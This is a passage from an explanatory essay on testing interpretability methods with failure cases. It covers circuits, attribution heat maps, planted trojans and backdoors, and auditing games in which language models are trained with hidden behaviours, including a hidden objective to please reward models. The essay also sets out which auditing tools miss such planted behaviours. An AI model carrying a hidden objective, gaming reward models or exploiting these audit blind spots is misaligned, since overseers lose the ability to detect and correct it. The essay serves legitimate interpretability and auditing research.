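# Using failure cases to test whether interpretability methods reveal the causes of model errors

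## What is a failure-case test, and what counts as the cause of an error?

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained AI model behaves as it does. These models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters. Engineers write the procedure that sets the parameters from examples, but nobody writes the rules that result. When an image classifier labels a sheep as a dog, there is no faulty line of code to find. Researchers instead use interpretability methods, which give explanations such as "this patch of the image affected the label most" or "these forty components produced the label".

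A failure-case test judges an interpretability method's explanation of a model by how well it accounts for failure cases, which are specific inputs on which the model gives a wrong or unwanted output. The explanation might do this by identifying what went wrong, leading to the same wrong answer, or showing which change would have prevented the error.

An error is easy to define when a task has a known right answer. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives every input a label, which is the correct answer, and a fixed set of candidate answers. The model chooses the candidate it scores highest, and it makes an error when that choice differs from the label. Other failures have no label to compare against. If a chatbot invents a file name, for example, a person or another model has to decide whether the output was unwanted.

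### The main methods

As a network processes an input, each layer computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Some interpretability methods use only the input and the output, some read the activations, and some change them. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, covers all the methods below.

Feature attribution scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, by its importance to the output. In practice, most of these scores measure sensitivity, or how much the output would change if that part of the input changed slightly.

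A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a short list of active features from a large dictionary, ideally with one meaning per feature.

Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average, to see what the component contributes. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to test how it affects the output. Steering adds a chosen direction *d* to an activation *a*, giving *a* + α*d*, where α sets the strength of the change.

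A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of some behaviour. To test one, they ablate everything outside it and compare what remains with the full model. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the two match.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a ladder from the theory of causation to sort the claims each method can support. The lowest rung is associations (does A go along with B?), the next is interventions (does changing A change B?), and the top is counterfactuals (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Attribution scores, probes and SAEs provide evidence of associations, while ablation, patching and steering provide evidence about interventions. A failure case raises a counterfactual question, since it concerns what would have happened on one particular input if something had been different.

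Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary patching does not support counterfactual claims, because a counterfactual needs a model of what to hold fixed while one thing changes. This looks too strict for a deterministic network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the network together with its inputs as a fully specified causal model. On that view, researchers can rerun the same input with one activation altered and see exactly what would have happened. Both papers agree that the rerun does not settle whether the altered component is *the* place where the behaviour arises.

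### Why errors separate explanations that successes do not

Suppose a model answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly, and someone offers the explanation "it does the task properly". That explanation implies the right answer every time, so it matches the model on 99% of the questions but accounts for none of the ten errors.

Zhang and colleagues score the two groups of inputs separately. Correct agreement is the share of inputs the model gets right on which the circuit gives the same answer. Error agreement is the share of inputs the model gets wrong on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer. If ε is the model's error rate, then

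overall agreement = (1 − ε) × correct agreement + ε × error agreement.

When ε is 0.01, error agreement can change overall agreement by at most one percentage point. The explanation "It does the task properly" has 100% correct agreement and 0% error agreement, so its overall agreement is still 99%.

A rival explanation is that the model does the task properly, except that it picks any wrong option that repeats the question's wording. If this explanation matched the model on 970 of the 990 right answers and gave the same wrong answer on eight of the ten errors, its overall agreement would be 97.8%. That is lower than the agreement for "it does the task properly" on the usual measure, but anyone who wanted to know why the model fails would prefer the rival explanation.

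A real calculation, a memorised fact and a lucky shortcut can all lead a model to the same right answer, so correctly predicting that answer doesn't show which one the model used. Which wrong answer a model gives depends much more on how the model works, so errors are a better test of an explanation. On a question with four options, three are wrong. If an explanation implies only that the model will make an error, a random guess among those three will match the model's answer about one time in three. With two options, only one is wrong, so knowing which wrong answer the model gave adds nothing to knowing that it made an error.

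For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues count it as a disagreement when a circuit gives the correct answer and the full model was wrong. The circuit may do the task better than the model, but it has lost whatever produced the mistake. The invented case is plausible. On one language task, under one common form of ablation, Zhang and colleagues found circuits that matched at least 97% of a model's right answers and fewer than half of its errors.

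A model's errors may tend to occur when its top two candidate answers have nearly equal scores. A small numerical difference between the circuit and the model is then enough to change the answer, so the circuit may fail to reproduce some errors because it is imprecise rather than because it is missing a mechanism. A fair test compares errors with correct answers whose top two scores were equally close.

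### Causes in the input, the computation and the training data

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) presents a method for generating short verbal explanations of a classifier's outputs. In one example, a classifier mistook a photograph of a jay for a little blue heron, and the method produced the phrase "wetland habitat". Competing methods produced phrases such as "bird in motion", which would fit many bird photographs and explain nothing about this mistake.

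If the wetland explanation is true, there are at least three correct answers to the question "Why did the model get it wrong?" One is a feature of the input, the marshy background. Another is a pattern in the training data, where most images of little blue herons show birds in wetlands. A third is an internal computation, in which some set of components turns marsh-like texture into a high score for "little blue heron" that outweighs the evidence from the bird itself.

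The phrase "wetland habitat" names the input cause and suggests where to look in the training data, but it doesn't identify which model components produced the error. The evidence for this cause is also indirect, since it rests on how well the phrase fits the composition of the training set. Showing the model the same jay against a different background would be a more direct test.

Other methods, known as training-data attribution, look for the training examples that shaped an output. One common version estimates how the output would change if an example had counted for slightly more during training. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) also marks the relevant regions inside those examples. In one case, a model had labelled a sheep as a dog, and the method traced the error to two training images in particular: a dalmatian that looks somewhat like the sheep, and a picture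 of a dog and a sheep in which the dog's region was the influential part. This helps someone cleaning a dataset, but it doesn't show which components inside the network caused the error.

So a method can correctly identify one cause without revealing anything about the other two. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments on the input can test, and sets aside both the internal computation and the training data. The distinction matters because each cause suggests a different remedy. A user can crop the photograph, while an engineer can ablate the components responsible, or collect pictures of herons on lawns and retrain the model. Someone who is certain of the input cause may still not know which components to ablate.

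### Necessary causes, sufficient causes and mere correlates

A cause is necessary for an error if the error goes away without it, and sufficient if it produces the error on its own. Barez and colleagues turn both definitions into experiments on a component. The test for necessity is to ablate the component and see whether the behaviour disappears. The test for sufficiency is to leave only that component active, or patch its activation into a run that lacks the behaviour, and see whether the behaviour occurs.

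The two can differ completely. In a hypothetical model, two components each add 2 points to a wrong answer, while the right answer gets 1 point from elsewhere. The model gives the answer with more points. The last column of the table shows the same example with 3 points for the right answer.

| Components left active | Points for the wrong answer | Output if the right answer has 1 point | Output if the right answer has 3 points |
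|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | Wrong | Wrong |
| First only | 2 | Wrong | Right |
| Second only | 2 | Wrong | Right |
| Neither | 0 | Right | Right |

If two components each add 2 points to the wrong answer and the right answer has 1 point, removing either component alone leaves the error in place, 2 points to 1. A researcher who ablates components one at a time will see no change in the output when removing either one, and may conclude that neither contributes to the error. But either component is enough to produce the error, so only removing both eliminates it.

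With 3 points for the right answer, the conclusions reverse, even though the components are unchanged. Removing either component now corrects the output, so each is necessary for the error and neither is sufficient alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats ablation as suggesting necessity only on the inputs tried, and steering as suggesting sufficiency only in the context tried. Both methods can also push activations to values that would never occur in normal use, which is a reason to run them on many inputs and compare the results with controls.

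Philosophers and statisticians call the 1-point case overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each enough to produce the outcome. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why this makes circuits hard to identify. In its minimal example, an input X is either 0 or 1, two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both reproduces every output of the full network. Preferring the smallest circuit does not single one out, because A and B are interchangeable.

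Forcing a node *on* does distinguish the circuits. If we set X to 0 and A to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B still outputs 0, so that circuit is wrong. The same experiment on B eliminates the circuit containing only A, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. The right experiment was obvious in this example, but finding interventions that separate redundant pathways is an open problem in large networks, where those pathways may exist for some inputs and not others.

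Real language models have this kind of redundancy. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites two earlier findings. Wang and colleagues found that when they ablated certain attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, other "backup" heads took over the job. McGrath and colleagues described the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for an ablated one. These cases pose a slightly worse problem than the two-component example because a backup may do very little until the main component is gone. The effect of the ablation then reflects both the component's ordinary role and the backup's compensation.

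Components that pass both tests can be rare. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on questions about capital cities. In one setting, interventions on components related to the country recovered about 85% of answers, but the selected components were both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of the examples. Those figures are for correct answers, and there is no obvious reason to expect components to pass both tests more often when the model makes an error.

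A correlate can predict an error without causing it. Suppose the invented model has a third component that becomes active whenever a question is hard but contributes no points to any answer. It may predict the error perfectly, but removing it would not change any answer, and activating it alone would not produce the error. Joshi and colleagues warn against mistaking correlates for causes when interpreting probes. If a probe can read a property from the activations, the property is decodable, but the model may not use it.

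Sometimes the model has not even learned the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes that predict the sentiment of film reviews, trained on the language model BERT and on 100 copies of BERT with random parameters. The probes on the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish them from the probes on the random copies at any layer. Much of what the probes picked up was evidently available without anything BERT had learned.

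Removing one component at a time cannot distinguish a component that only correlates with the error from a redundant cause, because the error persists in both cases. Researchers can distinguish them by testing whether the component is sufficient to produce the error, or by removing several components together, but not by using a probe alone.

### Testing an explanation when nobody knows the cause

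The invented model is easy to analyse because its points are visible. The true cause of a natural error is usually unknown, so researchers lack ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the cause against which to score an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that nobody can check such an explanation directly. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that interpretability claims be "falsifiable, reproducible, and predictive". Without ground truth, it is hard to find something that could prove an explanation false, but there are four main ways to do it.

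One approach is to plant a fault in a model. For instance, researchers might train a classifier on a dataset in which every picture of a heron has a small watermark, then check whether a method identifies the watermark. If it does, the method can find that kind of fault when it is present. Karvonen and colleagues consider it unclear whether success on planted faults carries over to natural ones.

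Another test is to require the explanation to reproduce the exact error. This suits circuits and patched models, whose answers researchers can compare with the full model's. A pass shows that the proposed mechanism is enough to generate that error, but not that the mechanism is complete. In the two-component model, a circuit with only one of the components reproduces the error but omits the other component. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat exact reproduction as necessary but not sufficient for a good circuit.

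Researchers can also edit the input and measure how the error changes. Karvonen and colleagues did this with Gemma-3-27B, Google's language model. They gave it a script containing a function that multiplies a random fraction by a parameter named "max", rounds down and adds a parameter named "min". With max set to 10 and min set to 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Passing such a test shows that the edited feature influences the error. It doesn't identify which model components respond to the names, or which training text led the model to respond to them this way.

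The last test is to attempt a repair by intervening on the model to turn the wrong output into the right one. A pass shows that the intervention prevents the error on the inputs tested, but not that it corrected the cause. In the two-component model, for example, steering can raise the right answer's score by 4 points, so that it wins 5 to 4 with both faulty components still at work. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a documented case in which patching changed a model's answer through a route that was unused before the intervention.

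A failed repair can also mislead. Suppose a method correctly identifies the first of the two components as a cause of the error. If ablating that component doesn't remove the error, the method will appear wrong.

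## Can explanation methods find a fault that researchers planted?

In an early test with a planted fault, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

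The aim was to test LIME, a feature-attribution method. LIME alters one input in many ways, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results to estimate which parts of the input mattered.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were correct, and the two errors were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. After seeing only the pictures and answers, 10 students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 suggested it might be using the snow. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

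Almost half the students had the right idea before they saw any explanation, probably because the two mistakes suggested it. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without an explanation, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. But the rise from 12 to 25 students seems too large for a second look alone to explain.

The experiment's designers could mark the students' answers right or wrong only because they had chosen the photographs. A planted fault similarly provides ground truth, but only if the model uses it. In the earlier example of watermarked herons, a model that already recognises herons by their shape may ignore the watermark, and a method that doesn't highlight it would then be correct.

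Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, check for this with a "spurious score". A spurious signal is a feature that goes along with the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. For a signal that the training data ties to class *j*, the score is

P(model answers *j* once the signal is added, given that it did not answer *j* before).

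They count a model as relying on the signal if the score is above 0.85, and as normal if the score is below 0.1 for every class and every signal in the study.

### Which faults do attribution methods expose?

Between 2020 and 2024, most tests of this kind used image classifiers. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) covered the broadest range of faults. It tested 15 feature-attribution methods, which produce heat maps of the important pixels, on faults in the training data, the model's parameters and the test input.

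| Source of the fault | What the researchers did | What the heat maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Put every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most methods highlighted the background |
| Training labels | Flipped 10% of the labels | Maps for a mislabelled image looked much as they did when its label was right |
| Model parameters | Reset a trained network's layers to random values, starting from the top | Several methods gave nearly the same map after the higher layers were reset |
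| Test input | Gave networks a kind of image they had not been trained on | Maps often looked like those from a suitable network, though they ranked the pixels differently |

The methods did best on the backgrounds. The network could sort empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal map that gave all the importance to the background. They used a visual similarity score that is 1 for identical images and almost 0 for random ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

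A more lenient comparison weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the background without the animal. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 on it. Because of this weighting, a high score mainly means that adding an animal changed the map very little.

For the mislabelled images, maps from a model trained on the wrong labels and maps from a model trained on the right ones had similarities of 0.73 to 0.99, so someone inspecting the maps would be unlikely to spot the bad labels.

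Resetting parameters revealed a more serious problem with some methods. Guided Backpropagation and several related methods trace the output back through the network using modified rules. Their maps stayed almost the same when researchers replaced the parameters in the higher layers with random numbers. These maps barely depend on what those layers compute, so they can't reveal an error that arises there.

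Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the model's answers and heat maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. They firmly rejected the models with mislabelled data, reset parameters or unfamiliar inputs, mainly because the answers were visibly wrong. For the model that relied on backgrounds, most testers said the heat map did not highlight the part they expected. The model's median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the three methods, and some testers still recommended it.

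Testers noticed that most of the models were faulty, but the explanations did little to help them. The task may be part of the reason, since most people can see when a model gets a dog's breed badly wrong. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that testers might rely more on heat maps in a field they know nothing about.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dispute the ground truth in the background experiment. They trained a model on the same data, and it did well on the animals alone, the backgrounds alone and both together. The 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that the model could answer from the background alone, but not that it ignored the animal, so a heat map that gave some weight to the bird might have been right.

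Their own design removes this ambiguity by making the original image useless for predicting the label. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, so no model's expected accuracy from the original content can exceed max(*r*, 1 − *r*). They then alter the images according to the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to one class only. With *r* = 0.5 the labels are coin flips, so a model that scores well must be using the alteration. The probability of guessing at least 190 of 200 coin flips correctly is below 1 in 10⁴³.

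Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models to separate pairs of similar bird species, using a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. About 70 of the models reached 95% accuracy. For each heat map, they computed the share of the total importance that fell in the region *F* where an alteration could appear:

share = (sum of |*sᵢ*| for pixels *i* in *F*) / (sum of |*sᵢ*| for all pixels),

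where *sᵢ* is the importance score of pixel *i*. The correct share is close to 100%. The best of the five methods, SHAP, averaged 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. Importance scattered at random would give 40%, so SHAP covered about half the distance from random to correct.

The methods also highlighted a watermark more reliably than the empty corner where one was missing, even though the model could use the watermark's absence to classify the other half of the images. SHAP did better when the watermark was more visible, which makes it less useful for finding artefacts that are hard to see.

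The results on text were even worse. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model reached 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using those words. People often treat a model's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to its summary of the text, as a measure of importance. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

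"Rationale" models, which first select some words and then classify from those alone, did much better. Nearly all picked out the articles almost perfectly. But when Zhou and colleagues tied only half of each review's articles to the label, the models also selected some of the irrelevant ones, which would mislead a reader about what the classifier was using.

### Finding a fault without knowing what to look for

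In all these experiments, the researchers knew what the planted signal was and scored the methods on images that contained it. An engineer checking a real model usually doesn't know what the fault is and may have no image that contains it. Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 study around this difference. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs, then used three measures to compare heat maps from faulty and normal models.

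*Known-signal detection* uses images that contain the signal. It measures how closely the faulty model's map matches one that highlights only the signal, so a high score is good. *Cause for concern* uses images without the signal and measures how closely the faulty model's map matches a normal model's. A high score is bad because nothing in the map would alert the engineer to the fault. *False alarm* uses images with the signal and measures how closely a normal model's map matches the faulty model's. A high score means the method will make a normal model look faulty.

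These are the scores for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, where the models had to estimate the age of the bones.

| Method | Known-signal detection (high is good) | Cause for concern (low is good) | False alarm (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

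Guided Backpropagation scores best on the known signal, but it also has the highest false-alarm score because it tends to highlight the tag whether or not the model uses it. Testing only faulty models would not have revealed this problem.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. The scores in the middle column support this only indirectly. Values of 0.35 to 0.39 count as weak similarity on the paper's scale, so for three of the methods, the faulty and normal models produced different maps on ordinary X-rays. But an engineer would struggle to use that difference, because she has no normal model to compare hers with, and a map of an X-ray without a tag can't show the tag.

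For the blurred background, the methods struggled even when the researchers knew what to look for.

The study also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. However, TCAV can only test concepts that the user thinks to supply.

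The user study's results are consistent with this. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate models from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy), and warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. Without the warning, the median rating for faulty models was 3 with each of three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. With the warning, only people using TCAV clearly rejected the faulty models, giving them a median rating of 2. The husky study is compatible with these results, because snow is easy to see and one of its two failure cases showed a husky in snow.

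A more modest goal is to show that *something* is wrong with a model. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested five methods on 24 abnormal image classifiers. They first trained 12 normal networks that differed only in their random starting points, to see how much explanations vary when nothing is wrong. A model's anomaly score on an image is

(average distance from its explanation to the 12 normal ones) / (average distance between the normal ones).

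The researchers averaged each model's scores over 50 ordinary images and counted a model as detected if its average was higher than every normal network's.

Ten of the abnormal models had stark differences in training, such as heavy noise added to every image, and each method detected nine or ten of them. Most of these ten also had visibly lower accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would have caught them anyway. The other 14 had subtler faults. Some relied on a class number printed in the corner of the training images, some were trained without one of the classes, one was trained on pictures with blurred faces, and some had a backdoor, so that a particular small change to an image would trigger a wrong answer. The methods detected between four and seven of these 14, and none detected any of the models with a missing class or the model trained on blurred faces.

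Denain and Steinhardt then tested whether the explanations could identify the inputs on which a model behaves abnormally, using a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Integrated Gradients had detected only one of the six backdoored models from ordinary images, but it scored between 94% and 99% at picking out the images that contained the trigger. Its explanations therefore showed signs of the backdoor once someone had a failure case to examine. The explanations didn't work this well for every fault, and more than half of all the scores in this test were between 40% and 60%.

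Feature-synthesis methods generate an image that pushes the model towards a chosen answer, rather than explaining an existing image, in the hope that the result will resemble whatever triggers the fault. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested these methods on trojans, another name for planted triggers. They put 12 trojans into one image classifier. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face. Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of jellybeans. The last four were everyday objects. For example, a fork in a picture might make the model answer "cicada".

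Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a trigger patch, which gave the methods an advantage. Most still struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did. This does not necessarily conflict with the backdoor result, because Denain and Steinhardt tested only whether the heat map looked abnormal, not whether it outlined the trigger.

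To test the synthesis methods, 100 people per method looked at ten generated images for each trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People chose the right trigger 47% of the time with the best single method and 49% when shown the images from all nine methods together. Results varied widely between trojans. With the best single method, 99% of people identified the sandwich trigger, but only 1% identified the jaguar-fur style.

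Casper and colleagues then turned the benchmark into a competition, which ended in March 2024. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page lists a $4,000 prize for beating the 49% record and further prizes for finding four secret trojans "by any means necessary". Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that one team set a new record by training an image generator to produce trigger patches. Two of the five entries for the secret trojans found all four, whose triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Trojans triggered by an image's style still went unidentified.

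Both entries that found all four secret trojans compared the trojaned network with a clean one. One looked for concepts that affected the trojaned network but not an ordinary network trained for the same task. The other looked for classes that the trojaned network confused and the clean network did not. Two entries that made no such comparison still found three of the four trojans, so a clean network is helpful but not essential, though no clean version exists for a model whose errors arose naturally.

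### Auditing games on language models

Since 2025, much of this work has moved to language models and taken the form of auditing games. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and an investigator (a person or an AI agent) who doesn't know the behaviour has to uncover it. Researchers call the altered model a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology. A tool's uplift is the investigator's success with the tool minus the same investigator's success without it.

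Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an early game in which the model's hidden objective was to please reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), teams identified this objective partly by inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench, a set of models with planted behaviours for comparing auditing methods. They trained several versions of each model, some with extra steps meant to make the behaviour harder to uncover, and found that some versions were easier to interpret than others.

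In other games, models have had hidden behaviours that are not errors, such as giving clues about a secret word, steering conversations towards Italian food or mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. Finding such a habit shows that a tool can reveal something unusual about a model, which is related to explaining a particular wrong answer but is a different task. False beliefs about how to bake a cake, another common choice, are closer to errors.

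In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted a clear failure by training models to let a patient's sex, age or race influence their answers to medical multiple-choice questions, for example by favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. Each question has a matched version without the demographic detail. If the fault was planted properly, the model gives the biased answer to the original question but not to the matched version.

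Several tools have helped investigators in these games. Karvonen and colleagues chose three tools for their own study because each had given uplift on models with planted behaviours:

- Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They have recovered the secret words in the word-clue games.
- Natural-language autoencoders are trained to describe an activation in ordinary prose.
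- Sparse autoencoders list the active features, as in the game that Marks and colleagues ran.

Steering has also revealed planted behaviours. Minder and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference in activations between an altered model and the original, amplified it, and added it back while the model wrote about unrelated subjects. The resulting text was often enough to identify the behaviour.

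A single uplift figure for each of these tools would be misleading, because Szablewski and colleagues found that success depends heavily on how the behaviour was trained in. They gave small language models one of three habits (eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a fixation on submarines) and trained each habit in seven ways. Three basic methods used example conversations, documents that mention the habit in passing, or pairs of answers marked as better and worse, and each was used both with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh method, meant to be more realistic, worked the habit into the data of the model's original preference training instead of adding another round of training at the end.

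A habit that appears more often is easier to notice, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the versions showed the habit at similar rates when prompted with a relevant subject. Nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the seventh version's. When the subject was irrelevant, the habit appeared in only 0.14% of responses on average.

The tools still gave very different results across versions. The seventh training method often produced the models that were hardest to interpret, but no other ranking of the methods was consistent across habits, tools and types of model. The tools did even worse on most "student" models, which had learned the habit only by imitating an altered model's outputs. Sparse autoencoders, which had helped Marks and colleagues' teams, gave so little valid signal here that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

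A tool can therefore succeed on one model and fail on another that behaves almost identically. Testing an activation oracle on only one of these versions would have led to a conclusion that depended largely on how that version was trained.

### Are planted faults easier to find than natural ones?

The main objection to all these tests is that planted faults may be unrealistically easy to find. If so, a method could pass every test and still fail on natural errors.

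Casper and colleagues concede that trojans might be much easier to find than real faults, because planting creates an unusually strong link between trigger and response. Their own results suggest that the strength of this link isn't the only factor. The style trojans worked on 82% to 100% of images, yet no method helped more than 45% of people identify any of them. Trojans triggered by everyday objects worked on only 31% to 43% of images, and for each one at least one method led 86% or more of people to the right answer. The kind of trigger seems to have mattered more than its strength, perhaps because most of the tools generate things that look like objects.

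A more serious reason applies to language models. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, often on data about only that behaviour. This narrow training leaves traces throughout the model. The difference that Minder and colleagues amplified carries information about the planted behaviour even when the model is processing text about something else. A tool that detects this trace has found evidence of recent, narrow training, but it may not have found anything that a natural error would share.

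To measure the trace, Wang and colleagues run the altered model and the original on 10,000 ordinary web passages, average the difference in activations over the first few words, and translate that difference into candidate words. If many of the words relate to the planted behaviour, the model is easier to audit than a realistic one would be. Models that learned false cake facts from synthetic documents scored about 75% to 78% on this test, where 100% would mean the trace contained no relevant words. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data made the trace harder to exploit.

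Like the competition entries, the tools also benefit from comparison with the original model. Szablewski and colleagues used such comparisons for their main results. A newly trained model with a natural error usually has no earlier version that lacks the error but is otherwise the same.

There are good reasons to distrust an easy success with a planted fault, but planting can also make a fault harder to find. Wang and colleagues examined models that the designers of an earlier benchmark had trained to answer only "yes" or "no" according to a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' other abilities. When someone asked one of them to explain a decision, it gave no reasons.

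Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models on the same rules with a gentler method, based on pairs of better and worse answers. They measured how well an investigator could work out the rule using the logit lens, a tool that shows which words a model's intermediate activations make most likely. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most.

Across 19 of the models that Szablewski and colleagues trained, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. This association is strong, but it doesn't show that the damage itself hid the behaviour, because the models were few and also differed in their habits and training recipes.

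Damage could also make a tool's uplift look larger than it would on an undamaged model. An investigator without tools can usually just talk to the model, but this is much less useful if the model can no longer hold a conversation, which lowers the baseline that the tool is compared against.

Results on planted faults may not transfer to natural ones, but planted faults are not always easier to find. Whether a test overstates or understates a method's performance on natural faults, and by how much, depends on how the researchers planted the fault. Inferring that a method will fail on natural faults because it failed on planted ones therefore requires some evidence that the planted ones were easier. Casper and colleagues are similarly cautious about treating failure on their trojans as strong evidence against a tool.

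Better planting can reduce the problem. Wang and colleagues recommend blending the altered model with the original by averaging their parameters:

new parameters = (1 − *q*) × original + *q* × altered.

Setting *q* to 1 keeps the full behaviour along with any damage, and setting it to 0 restores the original model. Values in between weaken the behaviour but keep the model more normal. In the medical models, blending preserved general ability better than the usual training did. As with the earlier models, success at uncovering the bias depended on how well the model had kept its other abilities.

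The reply to the realism objection is that researchers don't know the true cause of a natural fault in advance, as Zhou and colleagues point out. In the trojan competition, the organisers could tell whether "carrot" was correct because they had chosen the carrot. For a natural error, even a successful test with edited inputs can't rule out other causes.

Researchers who plant a fault know which training data they added and which inputs should trigger the fault, but not which components inside the network carry it out. For example, the researchers who planted the fork trojan know that forks can lead to the answer "cicada", but planting it didn't show them how the network gets from one to the other. Checking an explanation of the mechanism requires something more, such as a network that researchers built by hand to compute its answers in a known way.

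Planted faults are most useful for checking claims about inputs and training data, and for catching methods that report faults in sound models. Methods that succeed on planted faults still need to be tested separately on natural behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues chose three tools because of their record in auditing games, but the tools did not improve results on natural behaviours.

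## Do circuits that reproduce a model's right answers reproduce its wrong ones?

A circuit is a proposed set of the components that produce a model's answers. Researchers can test it by comparing its answers with the full model's, even when they don't know what caused an error.

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on naturally occurring errors. Many of the circuits they tested, including one of the best-known in the field, reproduced most of the model's right answers but missed most of its errors.

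### The indirect object task and its published circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, correctly predicts the indirect object of a sentence. One of their prompts is "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The next word should be "Sara", the indirect object, but the model prefers "Courtney", the subject. It rarely makes this kind of mistake.

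Their explanation is a three-step algorithm: find the names in the text, discard any name that appears twice, and output the remaining one. They traced these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of the heads detect that "Courtney" has appeared before. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "Courtney", and a final group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. The 26 also include the backup heads described earlier and two "negative" name movers, which lower the score of whichever name they attend to.

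Wang and colleagues tested the circuit with mean ablation, replacing the output of every attention head outside the circuit with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three different names. The average keeps the information that some name should come next, but not which one. They did not ablate the model's feed-forward layers.

A language model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit. In the full model, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. This gap was 0.46 smaller in the circuit, so Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

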